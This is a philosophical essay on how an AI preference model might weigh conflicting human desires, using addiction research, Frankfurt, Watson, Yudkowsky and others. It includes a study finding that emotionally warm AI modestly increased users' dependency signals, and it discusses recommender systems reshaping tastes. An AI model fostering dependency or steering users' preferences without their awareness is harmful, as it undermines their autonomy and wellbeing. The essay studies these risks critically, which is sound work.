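Their argument against ordinary choice starts with relapse. People who have been through withdrawal no longer face the pain of stopping, and they know better than anyone what addiction is like. If they were choosing normally, they should be the least likely to take the drug, yet they are much more likely to take it than people who never started. Becker and Murphy could reply that the two groups differed from the start, since whatever led someone to heroin at twenty may still be there at thirty. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why relapse so often follows a cue.

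Holton and Berridge argue against the view that addicts are compelled by their cravings. They cite a remark that William James attributed to an alcoholic, who said he would walk through constant cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. Real addicts, they say, would go around the cannon or wait for a lull. Smokers on a plane, for example, wait until it lands to smoke.

They place craving somewhere between a desire and an intention. We weigh up ordinary desires. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg, and then learns that Moscow would suit them better, usually stops wanting to go to St Petersburg. An intention results from this weighing up, and leads to action unless something interferes. A craving also leads directly to action, but nobody decided on it, and learning that the drug is harmful or no longer pleasant doesn't remove it. People can resist it with self-control, but that takes effort.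 Robinson and Berridge add that resisting once is easier than resisting every time. If Dana had one urge to bet each night and a 95% chance of resisting each one, independently of the others, her chance of getting through a 30-day month without betting would be only about 21%.

This account also explains why so many of the pilots in Noggle's discussion abstained, since they would have lost their jobs if they had failed a single test. Dana, by contrast, can always tell herself that one more night will make no difference, so she has less reason to make the effort on any one night. Holton and Berridge add that people who believe their addiction is beyond their control will try less hard to control it.

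How could a want become so detached from what a person believes? Holton and Berridge suggest that animals like us form some desires directly from experience, without first forming a belief about what is good. A simple way to do this is to keep a running average, m, of how good n samples of something have been, and to correct it with each new sample, v:

new m = m + (v − m) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine samples have each been worth 2, so m is 2. A tenth is also worth 2, but it contains a drug that boosts the dopamine signal, so it registers as 12. The average becomes 2 + 10/10, or 3. The desire has grown by half, with no extra pleasure to justify it. Holton and Berridge regard this as a clear case of irrational desire, because a system that normally matches desires to benefits has malfunctioned.

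They don't extend that verdict to gambling. As far as anyone knows, betting doesn't short-circuit the dopamine system as drugs do, so a gambler's desire must have begun with something that was pleasant or that the system otherwise registered as good. But the desire then fades very slowly, even if the pleasure has gone. On this account, Dana's desire to bet may have formed normally, and the problem is that it has persisted after the reason for it disappeared.

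### Enjoyment as the test of a want

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction leads quite naturally to a rule for AI systems, though they don't offer one themselves. Under this hedonic rule, a want should count only so far as it tracks enjoyment. Zhang and colleagues call the pull at the moment of choice "decision utility" and the pleasure when the reward arrives "experienced utility". Revealed preference measures decision utility, but a model that followed the hedonic rule would try to give Dana more experienced utility.

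The rule treats the cello and the betting differently if Dana enjoys one and has stopped enjoying the other, without needing a list of disreputable habits. It applies the same test to marathon running and pornography, which partly answers the liberals' charge of hidden disapproval. It leaves ordinary acquired tastes alone, since someone who has come to love olives both wants and likes them. It also gives the model a reason not to rush to open the app at midnight, because a strong request may reflect only a passing state.

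Following liking does much worse with things that people value but don't enjoy. Dana's early cello practice was mostly scratching and sore fingers. A defender can say that the pleasure came later and should count in advance, which seems right for the cello. But imagine she also spends her Sundays with a father who has dementia. She dreads the visits, and he no longer knows who she is, but she would be ashamed to stop. A model that followed liking would start giving her reasons to stay at home.

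She may take a quiet satisfaction in doing right by him, but if any sense of having acted well counts as liking, the rule no longer measures pleasure.

The neuroscience does not support discounting visits like these either. Holton and Berridge say that the desire to treat a particular person well, like the desire to be healthy, is often closely tied to what we believe. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish ordinary wanting, which rests on expectations and goals, from the pull of a cue. The experiments show that cue-driven wanting can exceed pleasure, but they give no reason to distrust ordinary wanting when it does the same. A more careful rule would discount only cravings that exceed both what the person enjoys and what they believe is worthwhile. That rule protects the Sunday visits only because it considers the person's beliefs as well as their enjoyment.

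Addictions that stay pleasant cause the opposite problem. In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Critics have used such findings against incentive-sensitization theory. Robinson and Berridge reply that the theory never required liking to fall, only wanting to grow out of proportion to it, though they accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. The hedonic rule still has a problem, because if a drinker enjoys the tenth year as much as the first, a model that follows enjoyment has no basis for advising against the drink itself, even if he has been trying to quit all that time.

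Under the words "only so far as", the model could ignore the growth in wanting and give the drink its original weight, but only if it could put wanting and liking on the same scale. Nobody has shown how to convert lever presses, which measure wanting, into licks of the lips, which measure liking. A hedonist could instead count all the pleasure and pain in the drinker's life, including hangovers and arguments. This view is more plausible and would probably count against Dana's betting, given what she feels in the morning. But it is a theory of what makes a life go well, and a model that applied it would overrule someone who knowingly preferred a shorter, wilder life or a harder, more useful one.

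Liking is also hard to observe. Adults mostly suppress the facial reactions that make it visible in babies, so a model would depend on what people tell it, and their reports can leave out a lot. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Pleasure also depends on a person's state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of food, which people enjoy more when they are hungry. If Dana enjoys betting only when she is lonely, her average rating will be too low for lonely nights and too high for the others.

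### Wanting and liking in a trial of friendly AI

Until recently, most evidence on wanting without liking came from drugs, food and gambling. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in conversations with AI. The study recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

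The researchers varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. At the warm end, the AI joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. There were five settings, from −1 to +1, and each participant kept the same one throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave some of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session.

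After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. People had come to find the warm AI somewhat less engaging and the cold one more so. They found the two equally helpful throughout. Moderate warmth, at +0.5, appealed most, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28.

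Attachment followed a different pattern. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their measure of wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with warm AI and rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, faster with warmer ones. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them declined. At the end, those who had used warm AI also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future nearly 6 points higher.

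Warm AI improved people's mood just after a conversation, by a margin that shrank over time, but after a month it had no measurable effect on emotional health or social connection compared with cold AI. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

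| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. Warm AI made this pattern more common, with one additional case for every 23 people who used it instead of cold AI. Among people who discussed personal matters with warm AI, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with cold AI.

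The comparison between warm and cold AI is the strongest part of this result because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, but the effect is modest. One extra case per 23 people, together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, implies rates of roughly 25% with warm AI and 21% with cold. Most of the people in the 23% would therefore probably have shown the pattern with a cold AI too. This analysis had no comparison group without AI, and it tested only for an increase.

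The 23% is harder to interpret. The classification uses only the direction of change, so someone whose liking slipped by a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the AI. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

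Sadness at the end of the week is also only a proxy for wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without feeling any urge to go back to it. In experiments like Wyvell's, researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal will work for a reward. Participants in this trial were paid for scheduled sessions, so it did not record how often they would have opened the AI on their own. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and the end of a pleasant month might make anyone sadder.

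Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. On the last day, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the 44% who did reported much more separation distress than those who left at once. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, although they were not randomly assigned to the two studies. But averaged over the settings, warm AI produced no more goodbyes than cold AI, partly because people with the coldest version said goodbye surprisingly often.

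These results don't show that anyone was addicted, because the trial did not test for impaired control or for continued use despite harm. Kirk and colleagues think their results fit displacement, in which AI takes up time that could go to something better, more closely than severe addiction. But the results are a reason to be cautious about first impressions. Developers often train AI models on the preferences people express after a single conversation, which is when the warm AI had its largest advantage. A personal preference model would make the same mistake if it chose a companion for Dana after one evening.

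A model that followed liking would correct that mistake by offering the companion less as its appeal faded. But the same policy would steer people away from many good friendships and marriages, in which early excitement fades while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues raise this comparison and answer that in a healthy relationship, attachment deepens as people benefit from it, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI each week and were no better off at the end. To tell the two cases apart, they had to ask what people got from the relationship besides enjoyment.

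## The case for following what the person endorses

Dana dreads her Sunday visits to her father, but she wants to be someone who makes them. She may well enjoy winning a bet, but she wishes she had no urge to gamble. A model that followed her enjoyment would get both cases wrong. Many philosophers think her own view of her desires is what counts, and a model that followed that view would get both right.

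### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, and which many animals have. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have a desire or to be rid of one. Dana, for example, wants to bet, but she also wants to be rid of that desire.

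Wanting to have a desire isn't always the same as wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he may have no wish to take it, and he might arrange things so that he couldn't. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. He calls the desire that moves a person to act that person's will, and a desire about what one's will should be a second-order volition. Dana has a second-order volition because she wants her desire to leave the app alone to be the one that moves her at midnight.

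Frankfurt then describes three people with the same addiction, each of whom takes the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he sides with the desire to abstain, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is "altogether delighted with his condition". If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to restore it. The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, and part of him may want to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

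A model given only their choices would calculate the same utility for all three. If it instead followed what each person endorses, it would have to treat them differently. A person endorses a desire when, on reflection, they accept it as one they want to have and act on.

| | Which desire he wants to win | What a model that follows endorsement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | The desire to abstain | Help him abstain, even though he always takes the drug |
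| Willing addict | The desire for the drug | Treat the drug as one of his goals |
| Wanton | Neither | Find no endorsement to follow |

Frankfurt thinks that adults act wantonly some of the time, and most people have presumably never asked themselves whether they want to be moved by a desire for tea. For choices like that, a model can fall back on ordinary preferences. It could also ask the wanton addict what he thinks of his habit, though he might form an opinion only because the model asked.

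Frankfurt later went further about disowned wants, which are desires that move someone to act although they reject them on reflection. In the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) denies that merely having a desire gives a person any reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire or reject it. Frankfurt imagines a father who adores his son and has a sudden urge to kill him. On Frankfurt's view, it would be absurd to say that the father's love outweighs a weak reason to kill his son, because the urge gives him no reason at all.

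On this view, the model should give Dana's desire to bet no weight in its account of her goals, even if her choices imply a high utility for betting. If it only gave the desire less weight, it might look for a compromise, such as a small bet on Fridays. But the discomfort of not betting still matters. Gary Watson, a philosopher who otherwise disagrees with much of Frankfurt's account, points out that an unsatisfied desire can make someone suffer. That is a reason to get rid of the desire, either by satisfying it or by some other means, such as a cold shower. The model could therefore help Dana through a craving without treating the bet as one of her goals.

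### Why the standard looks neutral

Frankfurt's account doesn't need a list of bad desires. Second-order volitions don't have to be moral judgments, and he allows that people may form them without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Whatever its designer thinks of wine or cigarettes, a model that follows this account helps a user give up a harmless nightly glass of wine if she disowns it, and buys forty cigarettes a day for a user who embraces his habit.

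The account also offers an answer to Foddy and Savulescu, who see no neutral reason to favour Dana's morning view over her midnight one. Her morning view is a judgment that she shouldn't act on her midnight desire to bet. The model would follow that judgment because Dana has already taken a side in the conflict. It would also have a basis for helping the drinker who enjoys his tenth year of drinking as much as his first but has been trying to quit throughout.

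A model also wouldn't need to ask people about every taste they acquire. Frankfurt thinks people accept their own desires by default, usually without noticing. The olive eater has presumably never reviewed his desire for olives, but he doesn't struggle against it, so the model can assume he accepts it.

Frankfurt also distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who cares about a goal wants to keep wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Dana might book a lesson or go to a concert if her enthusiasm for the cello flagged, but she would be relieved if her urge to bet did. This distinction doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of gambling. It also implies that Frankfurt's willing addict cares about the drug, because he would work to restore his craving if it faded.

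### Is a second-order desire just another desire?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that second-order volitions are themselves just desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires, but it doesn't explain why any of those desires should have special authority.

Suppose that at midnight Dana is sick of her scruples and wishes she didn't want to quit. She now has a second-order desire that supports her desire to bet, as well as one that supports her desire to quit. If we asked which of these second-order desires she wants to win, her answer would be a third-order desire, and she could have conflicting desires at that level too. If she didn't care which one won, she would be a wanton about her second-order desires.

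Frankfurt anticipated this regress and thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with a desire, so that no question about higher orders remained. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If the commitment itself gives a desire its authority, the higher orders are unnecessary, because a person can commit directly to a course of action.

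*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows Frankfurt's attempts to answer. In one essay, Frankfurt compares a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different result. However, a sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on who checks it, whereas on Frankfurt's view, what is important to Dana depends on what she cares about. Agreement among her higher-order desires shows that she is settled, but it doesn't show that she is right.

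In 1992 Frankfurt added the idea of satisfaction, by which he meant having no tendency to change one's condition. Peeters considers this too weak. If Dana loses hope after her tenth attempt to quit, stops deleting the app, and no longer has any inclination to change, her betting seems to be fully her own by this standard. Frankfurt's later lectures make that conclusion harder to avoid, because he allows that people can accept their desires "in weary resignation".

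Frankfurt could reply that someone who has lost hope usually still wants to change and would accept a painless cure. That is probably true of Dana, and asking her whether she would take such a cure could help a model. But some people may be too worn down to want the cure, and his account doesn't explain why giving up should count as consent.

Frankfurt's mature view is that a person acts wholeheartedly when the desire that moves them conflicts with none of their higher-order desires. Conflict between first-order desires doesn't matter, so an unwilling addict can crave the drug and still be wholehearted in rejecting the craving. But suppose Dana also thinks of betting as the one reckless streak in a cautious life, and would be a little sorry to lose it. Her higher-order desires would then conflict too. Frankfurt said in 1971 that someone with an unresolved conflict of this kind may have no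 second-order volition. If a model recorded that Dana disowned her betting, it would be recording a decision she hasn't made.

Watson's own solution is to distinguish desiring something from valuing it. He thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and seldom which of their desires they want to act on. Their values are the principles and goals that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, define a good and defensible life. The regress stops because a person can criticise one value only by relying on others, so nobody can step back from all their values at once.

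This seems a better basis for a preference model. Asking Dana what she thinks is worth doing with her evening is far more natural than asking which desires she would like to have. The approach also accounts for her irritation at midnight. Watson notes that some desires make people approve of what they want only while they want it, and regret it afterwards. If Dana wouldn't stand by her midnight opinion when calm, it isn't one of her values. But this answer builds a preference for calm into the standard, and it doesn't help when someone's calm judgment is the problem.

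### When someone condemns a harmless desire

Owen, another invented person, is 20 and gay. He grew up in a church that taught him desire for men is sinful, and he wishes he were straight. He has deleted and reinstalled a dating app four times, and feels ashamed each time he goes back.

In Frankfurt's terms, his case looks just like Dana's. He has a strong, recurring desire and a second-order volition against it, and he has repeatedly failed to give it up. An assistant that followed his endorsement would hide the app, filter out messages from men, and perhaps find him a course advertised as a way to change him. Yet his desire harms nobody, and at 30 he may well think that he needed to lose the shame rather than the desire.

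Watson describes a similar man, who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Watson contrasts this man with someone who chooses celibacy because he thinks it will make his life more fulfilling. The celibate sees some value in sex and loses something by giving it up, whereas the other man sees no loss in going without it. Watson uses the example to show that people can be estranged from a lasting desire as well as from a passing impulse. He doesn't claim that the estranged man is right, but Frankfurt's rule would still give the man's desire no weight.

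Watson's distinction between desires and values can help Owen in some versions of his story. People also absorb attitudes from their upbringing that their own judgment doesn't support. Someone taught always to avoid divorce may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in the marriage. Such attitudes resemble values, and going against them causes guilt, but Watson classes them with appetites because they persist whatever the person thinks. If Owen sees nothing wrong with two men loving each other but still feels dirty, his shame is what conflicts with his values. A model could detect this if Owen were asked what he believes as well as how he feels.

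If Owen calmly accepts his church's teaching and can defend it, though, Watson's test supports the condemnation. Frankfurt could still say that Owen isn't wholehearted, because part of him longs to love a man openly. But Frankfurt's ideal requires only that the conflict end, so Owen could satisfy it by losing his shame or by becoming so ashamed that he no longer had any doubts.

Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* rejects that ideal, arguing that being torn can contribute to a person's wellbeing. Owen is a plausible example. While he is still torn, he may yet decide that his church is wrong. If he had fully condemned his own desire, he would be more unified but probably worse off.

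Trying to disown a feeling can also do harm. Peeters describes an objection by the philosopher David Velleman, based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but would acknowledge only the love. Velleman thinks the patient became ill because he tried to separate himself from the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, whereas rejecting a desire in his sense does not. The distinction is fair, but an assistant that removed every trace of men from Owen's phone would do much to push his desire for them out of consciousness.

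Dana and Owen do have different reasons. Dana has lost her savings, and she would still have lost them if nobody disapproved of gambling. Much of Owen's suffering comes from the disapproval itself. A model could therefore ask users whether they would still want to be rid of a desire if nobody minded it.

The answers would need careful reading. Owen might say that God would still mind. A man whose drinking hurt only his wife might say that he would happily carry on if she didn't mind, but that her minding is an excellent reason to stop. The question also raises the liberals' charge of hidden disapproval again. Some people who disown a weekly bet or a glass of wine may do so only because they have absorbed other people's contempt for it. A model that followed what they said would enforce that contempt, even if its designers had no view on betting or wine.

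### When addiction shapes the endorsement

If Owen can be wrong to reject a desire, a willing addict can presumably be wrong to accept one. Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, argues that addiction itself can cause this acceptance. He agrees with Foddy and Savulescu that many people with addictions take drugs because they truly want to. They may be quite miserable, unlike Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his condition, but they don't reject the desire from any point of view they adopt, so they make little effort to stop.

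Most philosophical accounts of how addiction damages autonomy look for a mismatch between what people do and what they truly want, and they find none in these cases. The philosopher Neil Levy, for example, concludes that someone who always or usually prefers to use drugs has not lost autonomy. Henden thinks this conclusion counts against the accounts, because a severely addicted person who is losing his job, home and partner and still can't limit his drug use has lost control, even if he says that the drug is what he values most.

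Like Pickard, Henden looks at what drugs do for people. His explanation starts with those who take them to relieve bad feelings such as anxiety. When the drug wears off, the feelings return, often worse than before, so the person takes more. Over time, everything connected with the drug comes to matter more to them emotionally, and everything else less.

Henden combines this with the common philosophical view that people perceive what is valuable partly through their emotions. Someone who no longer feels anything about friends, hobbies or work may gradually stop valuing them. Eventually the drug becomes central to his idea of a good life, and he struggles to imagine any other. He can still choose, and may even be doing what he truly wants, but in Henden's view he has lost much of his ability to want a different life.

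Henden illustrates this with a man he interviewed and calls John, who first came out of rehab at 50. John's employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he didn't sober up, and his doctor had told him that continuing to drink would probably kill him. John knew all this, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry and of little significance", while life without alcohol was almost unimaginable. He bought a litre of vodka and went back to drinking with relief. A few months later, after losing his job and, temporarily, the use of his legs, he tried abstinence. He had been sober for eleven years when he told Henden that life was much better without alcohol.

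One worry about this account is that nothing a person with an addiction says could count in favour of the drug. We believe John when he says he wants to stop but blame the addiction when he says he wants to carry on. Foddy and Savulescu face the same problem in reverse, because they suspect that people who say they use drugs against their will have learned to say so because of stigma.

Henden applies his argument only to severe addiction, meaning at least six of the symptoms in the American diagnostic manual, and warns against strong conclusions even about that group. He also looks for evidence beyond the person's opinion of the drug. One sign is a loss of interest in things they used to care about, but that isn't enough, since a new baby or a love affair can crowd out old interests just as thoroughly. A better sign is that the drug fails by the person's own standard, as when John drinks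 to feel less anxious and ends up more anxious.

Other parts of the argument rely on standards that aren't John's. Henden thinks that whether someone manages their emotions well depends partly on shared social norms, such as how long and how deeply people should grieve. Under the norms of Owen's church, his desire would count as the disorder and his shame as a healthy response. A model that used such norms to decide whose endorsement to trust would give him the wrong answer.

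John's story is also limited as evidence. Sobriety worked for him, and drinkers who found it as bleak as they had feared would tell a different story. He says he would have rejected an alcoholic's life if asked at 26, but that is a guess about his younger self.

The argument still gives a model good reason to treat a severely addicted person's endorsement as weaker evidence than usual, but it doesn't justify ignoring that person. Henden applies the argument to trials that prescribe heroin to people with severe addictions, and thinks there may be legitimate doubts about whether they can properly consent. If doctors dismissed these patients' consent altogether, they could shut them out of a treatment designed for them. Experience seems to have changed John's mind. An assistant could have suggested a trial month without alcohol, which he would have been free to refuse, and asked him again at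 the end.

### Asking a better-informed self

Owen may know very little about how gay men live outside his church. John had the facts but couldn't feel their importance. A preference model could correct for both problems by following what people would endorse if they knew and understood more.

*Moral Realism*, a 1986 essay by the philosopher Peter Railton, contains an influential version of this idea, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the key passage. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his goals. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

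The last step matters because the better-informed person may want things that would be bad for the real one. If Dana knew everything, including tonight's results, she would bet on every match. That would be bad advice for the real Dana, who has to guess. But if we asked the all-knowing Dana what she would want her ordinary self to want, she would probably say that the real Dana should leave the app alone.

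Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a similar standard as the goal of a very powerful AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not get him what he wants. Under the full proposal, the AI would follow the wishes that humanity as a whole would have if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were closer to being the people we wish we were.

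The phrase about the people we wish we were brings Frankfurt's second-order desires into the procedure. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

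For Owen, however, the same procedure can give opposite answers depending on which improvement the AI imagines first. Owen wishes he were straight. If the AI first imagines him as the person he wishes he were, his desire for men disappears before anyone has examined the belief that led him to condemn it. If it first imagines him knowing more, including what it is like to live happily with another man, he may stop wishing to be straight. There is probably a good reason to put knowledge first, but doing so depends on a judgment about what makes reflection trustworthy, and Owen's pastor might not share that judgment.

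Other details raise the same difficulty. Railton's ideal self has vivid knowledge, which for John would include both the relief of opening the vodka and the pleasure of being sober eleven years later. An imagined John who had felt both would still have to decide how much each was worth. Watson's cool moment is also a mild idealisation, and someone who thinks people see most clearly when they are in love or grieving could object to it.

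One might let the person choose the procedure. Yudkowsky includes this idea when he says the AI should extrapolate our wishes as we would want it to. But Owen as he is now may choose prayer and the advice of his elders. If an improved Owen chooses instead, someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. The improved Owen's approval of the process that produced him isn't enough, because successful indoctrination also produces people who approve of it. In practice, a personal preference model could only predict what its user's ideal self would say, and its predictions could easily reflect the values of the people who built and trained it.

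Yudkowsky was aware of part of this danger. He measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as someone told him where it was. He might need long education and argument to accept other conclusions, and he could not understand some of them at all. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious as the distance grows, especially about steering people towards something rather than preventing something they would regret.

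Yudkowsky thinks a friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a wish-granting genie, which could do far more damage by obeying. A personal preference model with modest powers seems closer to a friend. Under the rule for friends, it could show Dana what she has lost and tell Owen about men who live happily with the desire he is trying to remove. But it would have to leave John with his vodka, because he had already heard the argument.

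## The case for judging a preference by how it was formed

Following what Owen and John endorse seems less justified given how their attitudes formed. Adults taught Owen to condemn himself when he was a child and offered him no other view, and John's idea of a good life narrowed over years of drinking. For reasons like these, some philosophers think a preference has authority only if it developed in the right way, and they apply this requirement to second-order desires too.

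### Sour grapes and personal history

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. People with adaptive preferences stop wanting something because they can't have it, without realising why. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. For example, someone on a low income might train himself to care less about money.

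Dana may have an adaptive preference. Since gambling away the money she had saved for a better cello, she has started saying that her old one has more character. A model that took this at face value would drop the new cello from her goals. Elster thinks adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return, whereas preferences based on experience tend to last. If Dana's interest in a new cello came straight back when she had the money again, her opinion of the old one probably had little to do with how it sounded.

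Addiction usually adds a want instead of removing one, so it needs a more general test. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele gives a reason to consider how a preference was formed. He imagines Ann, a devoted philosopher who built up her values over many years, and her equally talented colleague Beth, who cares about other things too. One night, without Beth's knowledge, brainwashers replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth is now as wholeheartedly committed to her work as Ann, and only their pasts differ. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not. Frankfurt disagreed, holding that it doesn't matter how people came by the desires they identify with. Mele seems right about Beth, but few real changes are so sudden or complete.

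John Christman proposed a test for ordinary cases in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A desire passes if the person paid attention to how it was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their judgment must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, with nothing blocking their ability to reflect.

Suppose the betting company gave Dana her first bet free and then learned to send notifications just after she got into bed. If she had seen this happening, she would almost certainly have tried to stop it. If she looked back at how she came to love the cello and saw that her teacher had praised her early playing far more than it deserved, she would probably laugh. The test separates two preferences that her choices alone would not distinguish.

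Owen's case is harder. He might resent the sermons that frightened him as a boy, or he might still believe them and say the adults were right to frighten him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Christman acknowledges that oppression can distort people's reflective judgments as much as their first-order desires, which brings back the regress that troubled Frankfurt's account. Philosophers have responded by requiring that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences. But in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), Christman doubts that the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine are in conditions that prevent reflection altogether. Owen's upbringing could have been quite harmful without disqualifying him as a judge of it, so his shame might pass the test.

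### Changes that a person can steer

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, asks whether a change in someone's values is legitimate. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures rather than on whether its policies are good. She wants to judge a change in values by the process that produced it because the change also affects how the person judges the result. They may now see as a gain what they would earlier have seen as a loss.

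All of Ammann's examples end with a person loving jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he comes to appreciate jazz. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

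Ammann asks how far each person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate by this standard and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed its recommender mainly to make money, and the system may have made it harder for Finley to notice what was happening and change course. Ammann offers this as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

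Users of a personal preference model will more often resemble Finley than Elsa. Dana installed the betting app herself and could probably have stopped without much trouble in the first few weeks, but by the fourth time she deleted it, she couldn't. Her change seems to have started legitimately and become less legitimate over time, so a model couldn't approve a new preference once and then stop checking. But the evidence against her betting is now her loss of control, which a clinician could see without knowing how the betting began.

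The standard also excludes some changes that people would welcome. Someone might enter a treatment centre and hand over his phone and car keys because he expects to want to leave in the first week. He directs the change at the start but gives up the ability to reverse it. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes, but thinks abandoning it would risk much worse changes.

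### Asking people how they want to be changed

Users could also tell the model which influences they accept. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preferences about what one wants from preferences about how one comes to want it, which they call preference-change preferences. Someone might be happy to come to love jazz but object to acquiring the taste the way Elsa did.

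They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that an influence undermines people's autonomy when they are unaware of it, because they then can't understand why they want what they want. On this account, manipulation and deliberately induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning (deliberately shaping one's own desires) are acceptable.

Dana could state such preferences before any particular want was at stake. She might welcome suggestions from friends and a trial lesson in almost anything, but refuse offers that arrive after ten at night. Another user might be happy for an algorithm to shape his taste in music. The model could then look for influences that break each user's rules. Franklin and colleagues mention "sludge audits", in which someone looks for design features that work against people's interests, such as needless steps that slow an action down.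 The model might find that Dana's betting app takes a deposit with one tap but requires six screens for a withdrawal.

Franklin and colleagues warn in a footnote that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. Dana may mildly wish that she found all her music without help from an algorithm, but the song she has played every day this month came from a recommender. A model that removed the song would be following the less important of her two preferences. Frankfurt, by contrast, gives a disowned desire no weight, however strong it is.

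The warning requires a model to judge how strong each preference is, which is hard to measure. If the model goes by what Dana does at midnight, her desire to bet will usually seem stronger than her wish to be rid of it. A fairer measure would be what she would give up, when calm, to lose the urge. That would count her wish to quit as strong and her wish about music as weak, though it again favours what she thinks when calm.

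### Growth toward a value one can't yet grasp

Many good changes would look suspicious if we demanded a full explanation at the start. In her first weeks with the cello, Dana couldn't have said much about what made it worth playing. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard calls people in this situation aspirants. They are trying to acquire a value they only partly understand. They know their understanding is poor and put much of their effort into improving it.

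Callard calls their reasons proleptic, meaning that people act on them in anticipation of a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Part of such a reason appeals to people as they are, and part concerns what they hope to become. Dana might practise tonight to please her teacher, but also because she suspects there is something in the music she can't hear yet. Someone who only wants to win a prize is what Callard calls ambitious, because he already understands what he wants.

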